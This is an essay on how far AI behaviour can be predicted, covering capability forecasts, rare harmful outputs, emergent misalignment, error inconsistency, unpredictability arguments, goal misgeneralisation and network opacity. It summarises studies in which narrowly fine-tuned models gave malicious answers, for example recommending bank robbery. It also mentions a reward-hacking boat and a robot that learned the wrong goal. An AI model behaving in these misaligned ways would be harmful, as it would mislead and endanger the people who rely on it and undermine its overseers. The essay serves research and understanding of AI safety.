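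Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by writing that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on its vertical axis. OpenAI now expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 (roughly one bit per token), according to overfeed.news. Nobody can work out from the loss what those capabilities will be.

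### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. On some tests, all but the largest models scored about as well as random guessing, and the largest scored much higher. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests.

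Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a test gives no marks for a partly correct one. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, and errors on different tokens are independent (in practice they often aren't), it gets the whole answer right with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With a probability of 0.8 per token, that figure rises to 11%, and with 0.95 it rises to 60%. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but a test that marks only whole answers would show almost no success at first and then a sharp rise.

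The HumanEval forecast shows how useful a finer measure can be. OpenAI's engineers used only problems that every model could solve at least once in many attempts, and estimated how often each model succeeded. A small model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will probably seem unable to solve it if given only one attempt, but the difference between one success in a thousand and five is enough to start drawing a curve.

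Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that some sudden jumps are foreseeable, but that doesn't make them unreal. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten reaches the wrong person, and someone worried that a model could break into a bank's computers needs to know when the whole attack will work. They also need to know how much training will raise the accuracy per token from 0.8 to 0.95, which the calculation doesn't provide.

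Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast, even though each answer is only one letter. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the three wrong ones 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 0.45 but one of the wrong answers 0.50, so it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, someone would have to predict how training will affect the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as one reason for the difficulty, and the researchers hope others will design tests whose scores change more predictably as models grow.

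Extrapolating a trend can even predict the opposite of what happens. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of whether it made money. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so GPT-4 could have been expected to do worse still. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that GPT-4 reversed the trend, and gives this as an example of its conclusion that "Certain capabilities remain hard to predict."

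### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers also want to predict how often a model will do something harmful. A test with a thousand questions is of limited help if the finished product will answer billions. If one answer in a million is dangerous, the test has a 99.9% chance of finding no dangerous answers, while a million answers have a 63% chance of including at least one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to get more information from the same thousand questions. Because a model samples its answers, a question that gets a harmless answer once could get a harmful one the next time. They measured the probability of a harmful answer to each question. For most questions it is negligible, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest probabilities. The task is then to predict how high the highest probability will be in a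 much larger set of questions.

Engineers use extreme value theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. The same theory suggests that if *p* is the probability of a harmful answer to the worst question in a set, −ln *p* should shrink by a constant factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. Suppose that −ln *p* is 16 for the worst of 100 questions and 12 for the worst of 1,000. The factor is 0.75, so −ln *p* should be 9 for the worst of 10,000 and 6.75 for the worst of 100,000. The probability of a harmful answer thus rises from about 1 in 9 million to 1 in 160,000, and is forecast to reach 1 in 8,100 and then 1 in 850 in the larger sets, whose questions nobody has asked yet.

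To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to get instructions for making it. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions for each forecast and checked it against a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword. Overall, 72% of their forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten of the true probability. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close.

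An error of a factor of ten would be poor for an insurance company. The forecasts outside that range must have missed by much more, because the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. But a developer who has seen no harmful answers in testing would learn a lot from a rough forecast that some are likely after release. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions instead of concentrating on the worst.

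Neither method explains why a model gives a dangerous answer to one question but refuses another with nearly the same meaning. Jones and colleagues didn't need to know this to make their forecasts, just as Halley didn't need to know what people in Breslau died of.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported the results of fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to programming requests with insecure code. The new model gave malicious answers even to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A record of past behaviour gave no reason to expect more than a model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise much the same.

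Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training one model on bad advice about car maintenance, they asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

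intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that training on a narrow harmful task would cause broader misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find this surprising because we would describe the training as teaching a model to write insecure code and the outcome as a model that is generally evil, and nothing in the first description would lead us to expect the second. The training evidently changed something in the network that our description of the task leaves out.

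Once researchers knew about the effect, they could reproduce it fairly reliably. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates for three models fine-tuned in medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 prompts outside those areas eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers, respectively, were misaligned. A developer who saw these figures could make a reasonable guess about a fourth model, trained on bad legal advice, without having a theory of why the effect happens.

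The same kind of counting can also mislead. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on two harmless datasets, one expressing aesthetic preferences and the other scatological preferences. The models' coherent answers to unrelated questions met a common definition of emergent misalignment 5.88% and 4.52% of the time, respectively. An earlier study had found a rate of 4.01% after training on insecure code. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that malicious training data caused the problem, unless the researchers also tested harmless data. Rates around 30% are harder to dismiss, but the experiments used different prompts and training data, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

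Researchers now have part of an explanation. Wang and colleagues compared activity inside GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning and found a feature they called a "toxic persona", which was active in every misaligned model they examined. Amplifying it in the original model made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four other models and searched a million web documents for text connected to similar features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Amplifying single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

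A network seems to learn how villains talk in its first stage of training, and later training on harmful advice seems to strengthen this more general pattern. The explanation came after the discovery, but it allows predictions that a table of past results doesn't. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes indicated misalignment before their tests of the model's answers detected any, and that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

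Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before any harmful training. They found that this activity could predict how well aligned the model's answers would be after the training. Emergent misalignment surprised experts in 2025, and about a year later it was partly predictable.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

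A model's mistakes are easier to predict if it keeps making the same ones. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 12 every time, and another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both are always wrong by 2, so each has an average squared error of 4. Somebody who has watched both models can predict the first one's next answer exactly, but can only say that the second is equally likely to answer 8 or 12.

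Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the right answer to the model's average answer, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. The first model's error is all bias, and the second's is all variance.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between bias and variance to language models to find out how more capable systems are likely to fail. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show bias. The paper calls a system that failed in a different way each time a hot mess, and its failures would resemble industrial accidents. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first model in the example and 1 for the second.

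The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs that automatic tests could check, and questions about AI safety. In most cases, each model answered every question at least 30 times.

In all the settings, errors were more inconsistent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Hard questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared long and short attempts by the same model at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were considerably more inconsistent, although they were about as accurate on average. Telling a model to reason for longer had a much smaller effect. It improved performance and, for every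 model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced the inconsistency.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

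Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is due to variance, so it can rise even as the model's answers become more consistent. Suppose that a model's squared bias falls from 4 to 0.5 and its variance from 4 to 1. The total error falls from 8 to 1.5, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 67%. A larger share of the remaining error is then error that people can predict only in aggregate.

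Some of that error can be removed by averaging. Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from several attempts by o4-mini at the same question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias didn't change. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has deleted a customer's files usually can't go back and average that action with other attempts.

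Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail inconsistently than by pursuing a stable goal of their own. This conclusion goes some way beyond their experiments, because the main tasks had clear right answers and training objectives that the researchers believed were well specified. They warn that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. The boat that drove in circles to collect points failed in this way, and its behaviour was easy to predict after a minute of watching it.

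### When conditions change

Forecasts from past behaviour hold only while conditions resemble those in which the data was collected. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 relied on small models trained by the same methods. Jones and colleagues assume that questions in the test and after release come from the same source, and they point out that this assumption can fail. If users discover a new way of phrasing dangerous requests, the worst question in next month's traffic may be far worse than any curve fitted to this month's would suggest.

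One remedy is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would fail in various ways with real users. The team registered its predictions and scoring rules before looking at the outcomes. It filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the results. The revised forecasts were blind, but not made entirely before release.

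Even the record of past behaviour contained an error. In the registered documents, the researchers listed the rate at which the older GPT-5.2 fabricated facts as 74 incidents per 100,000 responses, but the correct figure was 267.7. Anyone who used the wrong figure as a baseline would have started from less than a third of the true rate.

A simulation can reproduce how people use a model now, but the developer may later connect the model to email, or a customer may fine-tune it on a narrow task, as Betley and colleagues did. Someone who has only a record of the model's behaviour can't tell which of these changes will matter until they have a new record. Halley's table had the same limitation. An annuity seller could use it for many ordinary years, but it couldn't show what would happen if Breslau got clean drinking water. Someone who knew that dirty water spreads typhoid could have predicted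 that fewer people would die, before any city had the figures to show it.

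## Predicting a system that is better at the task than you are

People can also predict what a system will do from its goal and how good it is at achieving that goal. The usual example is Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that we can't predict Stockfish's moves, because we would have to play at least as well as it does, but we can easily predict that it will beat us.

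Chess ratings put a number on the second forecast. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, and a draw counts as half a win, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700 and the human record, set by Magnus Carlsen, as 2882. The 818-point difference gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.991 per game, so Carlsen at his best could expect about one point from 112 games, most likely from two draws. Engines seldom play people, so the figure is rough, but Stockfish is clearly stronger. In 2020 Komodo, a weaker engine, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down.

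### How the result can be surer than the moves

The two forecasts seem to conflict. The rules of chess are fully known and the moves determine the result, so it seems that someone unsure of every move should be at least as unsure who will win.

Suppose a chess position has ten legal moves, and exactly one of them wins. A beginner can't tell which, and gives each a probability of 0.1. If a strong engine is about to move, the beginner can still be almost certain that it will win, because it will find the winning move. Now suppose a computer instead picks the move at random, using the beginner's probabilities. It will win one time in ten, and if it has to get through five such positions in a row, one time in 100,000. The beginner's forecast of the next move is the same for the engine and the random player. The beginner doesn't know which move wins, although the rules of chess determine it.

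Eliezer Yudkowsky described this contrast in October 2008. He imagined guessing Garry Kasparov's next move in every possible position, then playing against a computer that drew its moves at random from his guesses. His predictions for both opponents would be the same, but he would beat the computer easily and lose to Kasparov. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, retells the story with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, and an imaginary "RandomBlue".

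The two opponents differ most when they do something unexpected. Deep Blue plays the move its calculations rate highest. If it plays a move that an observer thought very unlikely, the observer should suspect that the move is better than it looks and expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the move is probably a blunder.

A mind that could follow every line of play couldn't hold such different views of the two opponents. It could multiply the probabilities of the moves in each possible game, then add up the results for the games that end in a win. With 30 legal moves at each of 80 turns, there are about 10¹¹⁸ games, too many for anyone to do this. If someone could, the observer's own guesses would give Deep Blue the same poor chances as RandomBlue, and the observer would have to revise those guesses. People instead rely on what they know about Deep Blue's skill and purpose.

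In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion of one of Yudkowsky's posts, a reader objected that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but a thousand tosses will almost certainly give between 450 and 550 heads, and coins aren't intelligent. The reader is right that a predictable total from unpredictable steps isn't a sign of intelligence. But the forecast for the coin is calculated from the probabilities of the individual tosses. An observer can't forecast Deep Blue's results that way, because the observer assigns the same probabilities to its moves as to RandomBlue's.

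In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drove him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He couldn't predict the turns, but he could predict that they would arrive. The friend doesn't have to be cleverer than the passenger, who could predict most of the turns with a map. By contrast, a chess beginner who knows all the rules would still be surprised by Stockfish's moves.

### Vinge and the opaque wall

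The idea that we can't foresee what a superior mind will do owes much to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Early in his career he tried to write a story about the first human being with amplified intelligence. In a passage that Arbital reprints, he recalls that the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the problem from fiction to the real future. He wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to minds greater than their own.

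Vinge extended the claim of unpredictability from a superior mind's actions to the whole future after it arrives, which is a much larger claim. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two people who rejected it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also argued that anyone who knew its values could predict roughly how it would arrange the matter it reached. The physicist Michael Nielsen called it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions, since the laws of physics would still rule some things out. These forecasts may be wrong, but they are the same kind of forecast as predicting that Stockfish will win.

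Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to actions. It holds that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses, which a person can learn to play perfectly, so no program can do better.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof of a similar claim about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. The claim is that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. In outline, the proof runs:

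1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. The supposition therefore leads to a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy adds that this doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than random guesses. It only limits how good they can get.

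One objection to the third step is that someone could predict Stockfish's moves by running a second copy of it. If each copy runs on a single processor thread, and both start in the same state and search to the same fixed depth, they will choose the same moves. The owner of the second copy can therefore predict every move and also play it, as the second step requires. They play as well as Stockfish while using the copy, but they may otherwise be a beginner who doesn't even know how a knight moves.

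Arbital avoids this objection by limiting the principle to people who predict "without machine aid". One reader replied that a person could, in theory, do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work, and about 1,100 years to predict a move that took it three minutes. The reader wondered whether this made Deep Blue more intelligent than people or just faster.

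Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in 1993. He called a mind like ours that ran much faster "weakly superhuman", but doubted that superhuman intelligence was only a matter of speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. Given enough time to think, a person might anticipate a weakly superhuman mind. A novelist does something like this by spending a month constructing a puzzle that a detective solves in one minute. But extra time might never be enough to anticipate a mind that differed from ours as ours does from a dog's. A person could still carry out the program's steps by hand, as a very slow copy of it, so the proof needs a time limit as well as a ban on machines.

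The conclusion is only that nobody can predict all of a system's decisions. People may still be able to predict most of them. When Stockfish has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. When Yampolskiy published the paper in a journal in 2020, he made this limit clear in a longer title, which refers to the impossibility of "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

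In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) concede that the proof leaves room for predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and they ask how much predictability is sufficient. That depends on what people need to know. A bank that uses an AI agent has to be confident that the agent won't send customers' money to a stranger, but it doesn't have to predict the wording of the agent's emails.

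The same survey classes the proof as not rigorous and questions its definition of "superhuman". It is unclear how skill at one task relates to general intelligence. Someone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves unaided would be an excellent chess player but might be ordinary at everything else, and Stockfish itself can only play chess.

Even in chess, Stockfish isn't better than people in every position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes a position where White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. A person can see this quickly, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search gets close to the point where the rules declare a draw. So Stockfish is smarter than people at chess only if "smarter" means better overall, rather than better in every situation. If a superintelligence is smarter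 only in that sense, people may be able to predict everything it does in the areas where it has no advantage over them.

Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a system will surprise us in proportion to how much more intelligent it is than we are. RandomBlue is a counterexample. It plays worse than the observer, but if the observer's probabilities are well calibrated, so that moves given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, it will surprise the observer about as often as Deep Blue does. Similarly, a grandmaster can't foresee every blunder a beginner will make, and Wolfram's Rule 30 is hard to predict although it isn't intelligent.

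The proof does establish the more modest claim that a person working unaided can't foresee, in time to use them, all the decisions that make a system better than they are at a task. If they could, they could make the same decisions and do the task equally well. This applies to Stockfish today and doesn't depend on defining superintelligence, but it gives no estimate of how many decisions the person will miss or how much those decisions matter.

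### Can a system predict itself?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to rule out even coarse predictions, such as whether a very intelligent system will do harm. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If people had a fairly simple method for predicting whether the system would decide to do harm, the system could apply the method to itself and learn its decision in advance. They conclude that no such method can exist.

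Their own example suggests a problem with this argument. Someone choosing between pasta and ratatouille for dinner may not know which they'll pick until they have thought about it, but they can be extremely confident that they won't decide to poison their guests. Weighing reasons leaves only some results open, and the ones that matter for safety may be among those that people can predict. If the argument requires absolute certainty, it proves little, because engineers aren't absolutely certain about bridges either.

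### What outcome prediction needs

We can predict that Stockfish will win only because we know that it plays to win. If somebody secretly altered it to lose as quickly as possible, it could be just as skilful, but a forecaster who didn't know about the change would get nearly every result wrong. There is little doubt that the ordinary version plays to win, because people wrote its rule for choosing moves and have the results of a huge number of games.

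If Anyone Builds It extends the example to AI systems that act in the world, arguing that the smarter they are, the easier it becomes to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward." This is plausible if we know the destination, but if we don't, greater skill can make the outcome harder to predict. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a system is aiming at A and a 40% chance that it is aiming at B. If the system is weak, reaching its goal 30% of the time and otherwise changing nothing, the forecast is 18% for A, 12% for B and 70% for no change. If it is strong and succeeds 99% of the time, the forecast is about 59% for A, 40% for B and 1% for no change. The best guess for the weak system, no change, would be right 70% of the time, while the best guess for the strong system, A, would be right only about 59% of the time.

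Even these probabilities are hard to estimate. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considered many goals a future AI system might have and tried to quantify the uncertainty. The forecast was part of the work on a scenario, and the writers eventually had to choose one possibility to depict.

Even a very capable system can only reach a goal that is achievable. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that, because of chaos, uncertainty at the scale of atoms limits what even the most intelligent forecaster can predict. Chess has no such uncertainty, so it may lead us to overestimate what intelligence can achieve elsewhere. But a system can often reach its goal without forecasting very far ahead. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, although the air moves chaotically, by repeatedly measuring the temperature and correcting it. The chess example is therefore a better guide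 when a system has many chances to correct its course than when everything depends on one long-range forecast.

### When nobody knows the goal

People may not even know a trained network's goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the argument that people don't need to predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as long as they know that the move will bring it closer to winning. They reply that this argument assumes the hardest part, knowing the goal, and they examine three things that "knowing the goal" could mean.

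Saying that a system has a goal could mean that programmers wrote the goal into it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this would solve the problem, but consider it a fantasy for the kind of AI that companies are building. The claim could also be shorthand for how the system tends to behave, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. They argue that using the goal to predict the behaviour is then circular. This seems too strong, because a record of behaviour can support forecasts, as Halley's table did. But a goal in this sense adds nothing to the record, so it doesn't help when conditions change.

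The remaining possibility is that the network acquired a goal in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers believe it has learned to solve labyrinths. But when somebody takes it outside and gives it red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to prefer red floors.

More runs in the same labyrinth wouldn't have warned the trainers. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the odds between two possible goals change like this:

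new odds = old odds × (probability of the behaviour under goal 1 / probability of the behaviour under goal 2)

A robot that seeks the red square and a robot that seeks red floors both go to the red square. Because the behaviour is equally probable under either goal, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand successful runs would not change the odds between the two goals.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three theories about what might motivate a powerful AI. The AI might pursue reward for its own sake, acquire a mixture of habits that depend on context, or end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. In each case it could behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards, so we can't tell from its success in training which theory is right. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that systems that behave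 very similarly or even identically in training can produce radically different outcomes once they are in use.

We also can't always find a system's goal by looking at what it achieves. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey includes a proof that behaviour alone can't separate what an agent prefers from how it plans, even if we favour the simplest explanation. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and failing, or trying to lose and succeeding. We usually assume the player is trying to win because of what we know about people, but this knowledge may not apply to a trained network.

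Researchers can get better evidence. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* recommends studying the inside of the model and running experiments in which competing motives would lead to different behaviour. The robot's trainers, for example, could have put a pot of red paint in the labyrinth. But they would have had to think of that experiment, and they would have been more likely to do so if they already suspected that the robot cared about the colour.

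A more sceptical view is that there may be no definite goal to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that measures of goal-directedness aren't objective and only show how well a formal model fits a system. We can accept this and still predict that Stockfish will win, because "it plays to win" fits its behaviour so well. But "it looks for the red square" also fitted the robot's behaviour perfectly until the paint appeared. A forecaster needs to know whether the description will keep fitting, whether or not the goal is real.

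We may be able to make some forecasts without knowing a system's particular goal. In an Arbital example, people find a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables. They could infer that it moves electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Many goals require energy, so we might expect very capable AI systems to acquire it whatever their other goals. Yampolskiy even calls such intermediate goals universal, but how far this reasoning applies to trained networks is disputed.

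### What Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee

Deep Blue's programmers had written the program, so they knew how it compared positions and chose between moves, and they knew it would play to win. They still couldn't predict its moves by thinking about chess. If they could have, they would have been good enough to beat Kasparov themselves.

The programmers couldn't predict the program's moves because it could calculate more than they could in the same time. Even knowing every detail of its design wouldn't have closed that gap. They could have predicted the moves by running a second copy of the program, so the moves were unpredictable to the programmers on their own but not unpredictable in themselves.

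The robot's trainers lacked a different kind of knowledge, because they didn't know what the robot had learned to seek. They could have found out by understanding its network better. The same may be true of developers of language models. If they learned what a model was aiming at, they could better predict where its actions would lead, but a model that was better at mathematics than they were would still find proofs they hadn't thought of.

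## What opacity means and to whom a system is opaque

Deep Blue could examine some 36 billion positions before making a single move, so even the people who wrote it couldn't follow how it reached its choice. Philosophers call a process like this opaque. Paul Humphreys introduced the term in work on computer simulations, and Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, quotes his 2009 definition, which most later writers start from. In plainer words, it has two parts:

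- A process is opaque to someone at a given time if, at that time, they don't know all the elements of it that matter for what they can learn from it.
- A process is essentially opaque to someone if their own nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements.

Both parts describe a relation between a process and a knower. Plain opacity also depends on the time, so a program can stop being opaque to a student who reads the manual. Essential opacity lasts as long as the knower's nature stays the same, and whether people can overcome their limits is a separate question. Greif warns against treating essential opacity as a fact about the process alone. Humphreys thought that some computer-based science might be inaccessible to humans but accessible to AI systems. People also want to know different things, so an element of the process that matters to one person may not matter to another.

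### Three processes and three knowers

Suppose someone types 7,919 × 6,841 into a calculator and gets 54,173,879. The calculation is opaque to them at that moment, but they can remove the opacity by working out the product by hand, adding 7,919, 316,760, 6,335,200 and 47,514,000. If the two numbers had 10,000 digits each, the same method would take 100 million single-digit multiplications, or more than three years at one per second without a break. No unaided person, including an engineer, could know every step. The calculation is therefore essentially opaque to all of them if understanding it requires knowing every step, but even a ten-year-old can understand it if knowing the method is enough.

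The definition therefore depends heavily on what counts as relevant. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, note that philosophers often leave this vague. Some count only the steps of the computation, while others include the choices people made when setting it up.

A climate simulation is opaque to most people who see its forecasts on the news, because they know neither the equations nor the code. The modellers who build it know both. But *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who holds that climate models are somewhat opaque even to modellers, because they don't always know which features account for a model's successes and failures. This is partly because modellers add corrections. The atmosphere in one simulation from the 1950s became unstable, and modellers fixed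 this with a formula that conserves kinetic energy, although real air loses some of it as heat. If a corrected simulation gets the rainfall right, modellers may not know whether the physics or the correction is responsible.

A team with computers can switch the correction off, run the simulation again and compare the results, but this can't always settle the matter. Doboszewski and Elder describe simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which astronomers checked against eleven observational constraints. None of the standard simulations met all eleven. Six less conventional ones did at first, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran it for longer. Doboszewski and Elder argue that although people wrote the equations, the astronomers can't tell which features are responsible for the successes and failures, a kind of opacity that predates large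 neural networks.

Someone who uses a language model through a chat window has neither its weights nor the expertise to make sense of them. An engineer at the company that built it has both but doesn't know the algorithm the model uses. A team with computers can record every multiplication behind an answer. If the record counts as something the team knows, no step of the calculation is opaque to the team, but they may still be unable to say how the model adds 73 and 37. With the 10,000-digit multiplication, by contrast, people knew the method but couldn't get through the steps.

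### Secrecy, training and scale

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder summarise. A company or government may keep a system secret, people may lack the training to read it, or it may be too large and complicated for anyone to follow. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is an example of secrecy. Its documentation suggests that it isn't especially complicated, so experts could probably understand it if its maker published the program, though people who can't program would also need training.

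Publishing how a model was made, or teaching people how such models work, would do little about the opacity caused by scale. Olmo 3's developers are experts and published their recipe, but they can't follow what all 32 billion weights in its larger version do together. When people complain that a chatbot is a black box, it matters which cause they mean. A law that forced companies to publish their weights would end the secrecy, but researchers would still be unable to follow what the weights do together, as the companies' own engineers are now.

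In 2020 Kathleen Creel divided the knowledge a person needs for a program to be transparent into three kinds: knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, of how the code carries it out, and of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input. Suppose a payroll program underpays an employee. The rule for overtime may be wrong, a programmer may have made a mistake in coding the right rule, or a clerk may have entered last month's hours. Someone who knows only the rule can't detect the programmer's mistake or the clerk's.

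Language models can be opaque in all these ways. Thinking Machines learned how a model had run when it traced differences in the model's answers to the number of requests in a batch. But the largest gap is in knowledge of the algorithm, and people who don't know the algorithm can't say how the weights carry it out either.

### Which properties make a network opaque

Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, looked for the source of opacity in the networks themselves. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they can't say how its weights resulted from the training data. A doctor could likewise explain a cancer diagnosis from the case at hand, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray, or from past cases, by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier cancer patients.

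Søgaard considered five properties that writers have blamed for opacity. Removing one of them from a network would be a poor test, because another might keep the network opaque. (A book with a difficult subject and long sentences is still hard to read after an editor shortens the sentences.) He therefore started with models that people find easy to understand and asked whether they would become opaque if he added a property. One was a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules. Another was a small Naive Bayes classifier, which uses counts from the data to estimate how strongly each feature favours each answer, then combines the estimates as if the features were independent. He reached these conclusions:

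| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values on a smooth scale instead of separate categories | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: outputs that don't change in proportion to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal variables with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: learning from small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference |

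A small Naive Bayes classifier might classify a film review as positive because eight favourable words outweigh four unfavourable ones. With thousands of words of different strengths, the arithmetic is the same, but nobody can follow the whole calculation in their head. The origin of each number is still clear at any size, because anyone can repeat the count that produced it.

The properties in the middle of the table cause little difficulty in small amounts. A rule that applies to people over six feet tall and over 15 years old uses continuous values, and an income tax that starts above a threshold is nonlinear, but neither is hard to follow. An internal variable with no obvious meaning may be no harder to understand than "mass" used as shorthand for volume times density. If a long chain of such variables becomes baffling, Søgaard attributes that to its length, which is again a matter of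 size.

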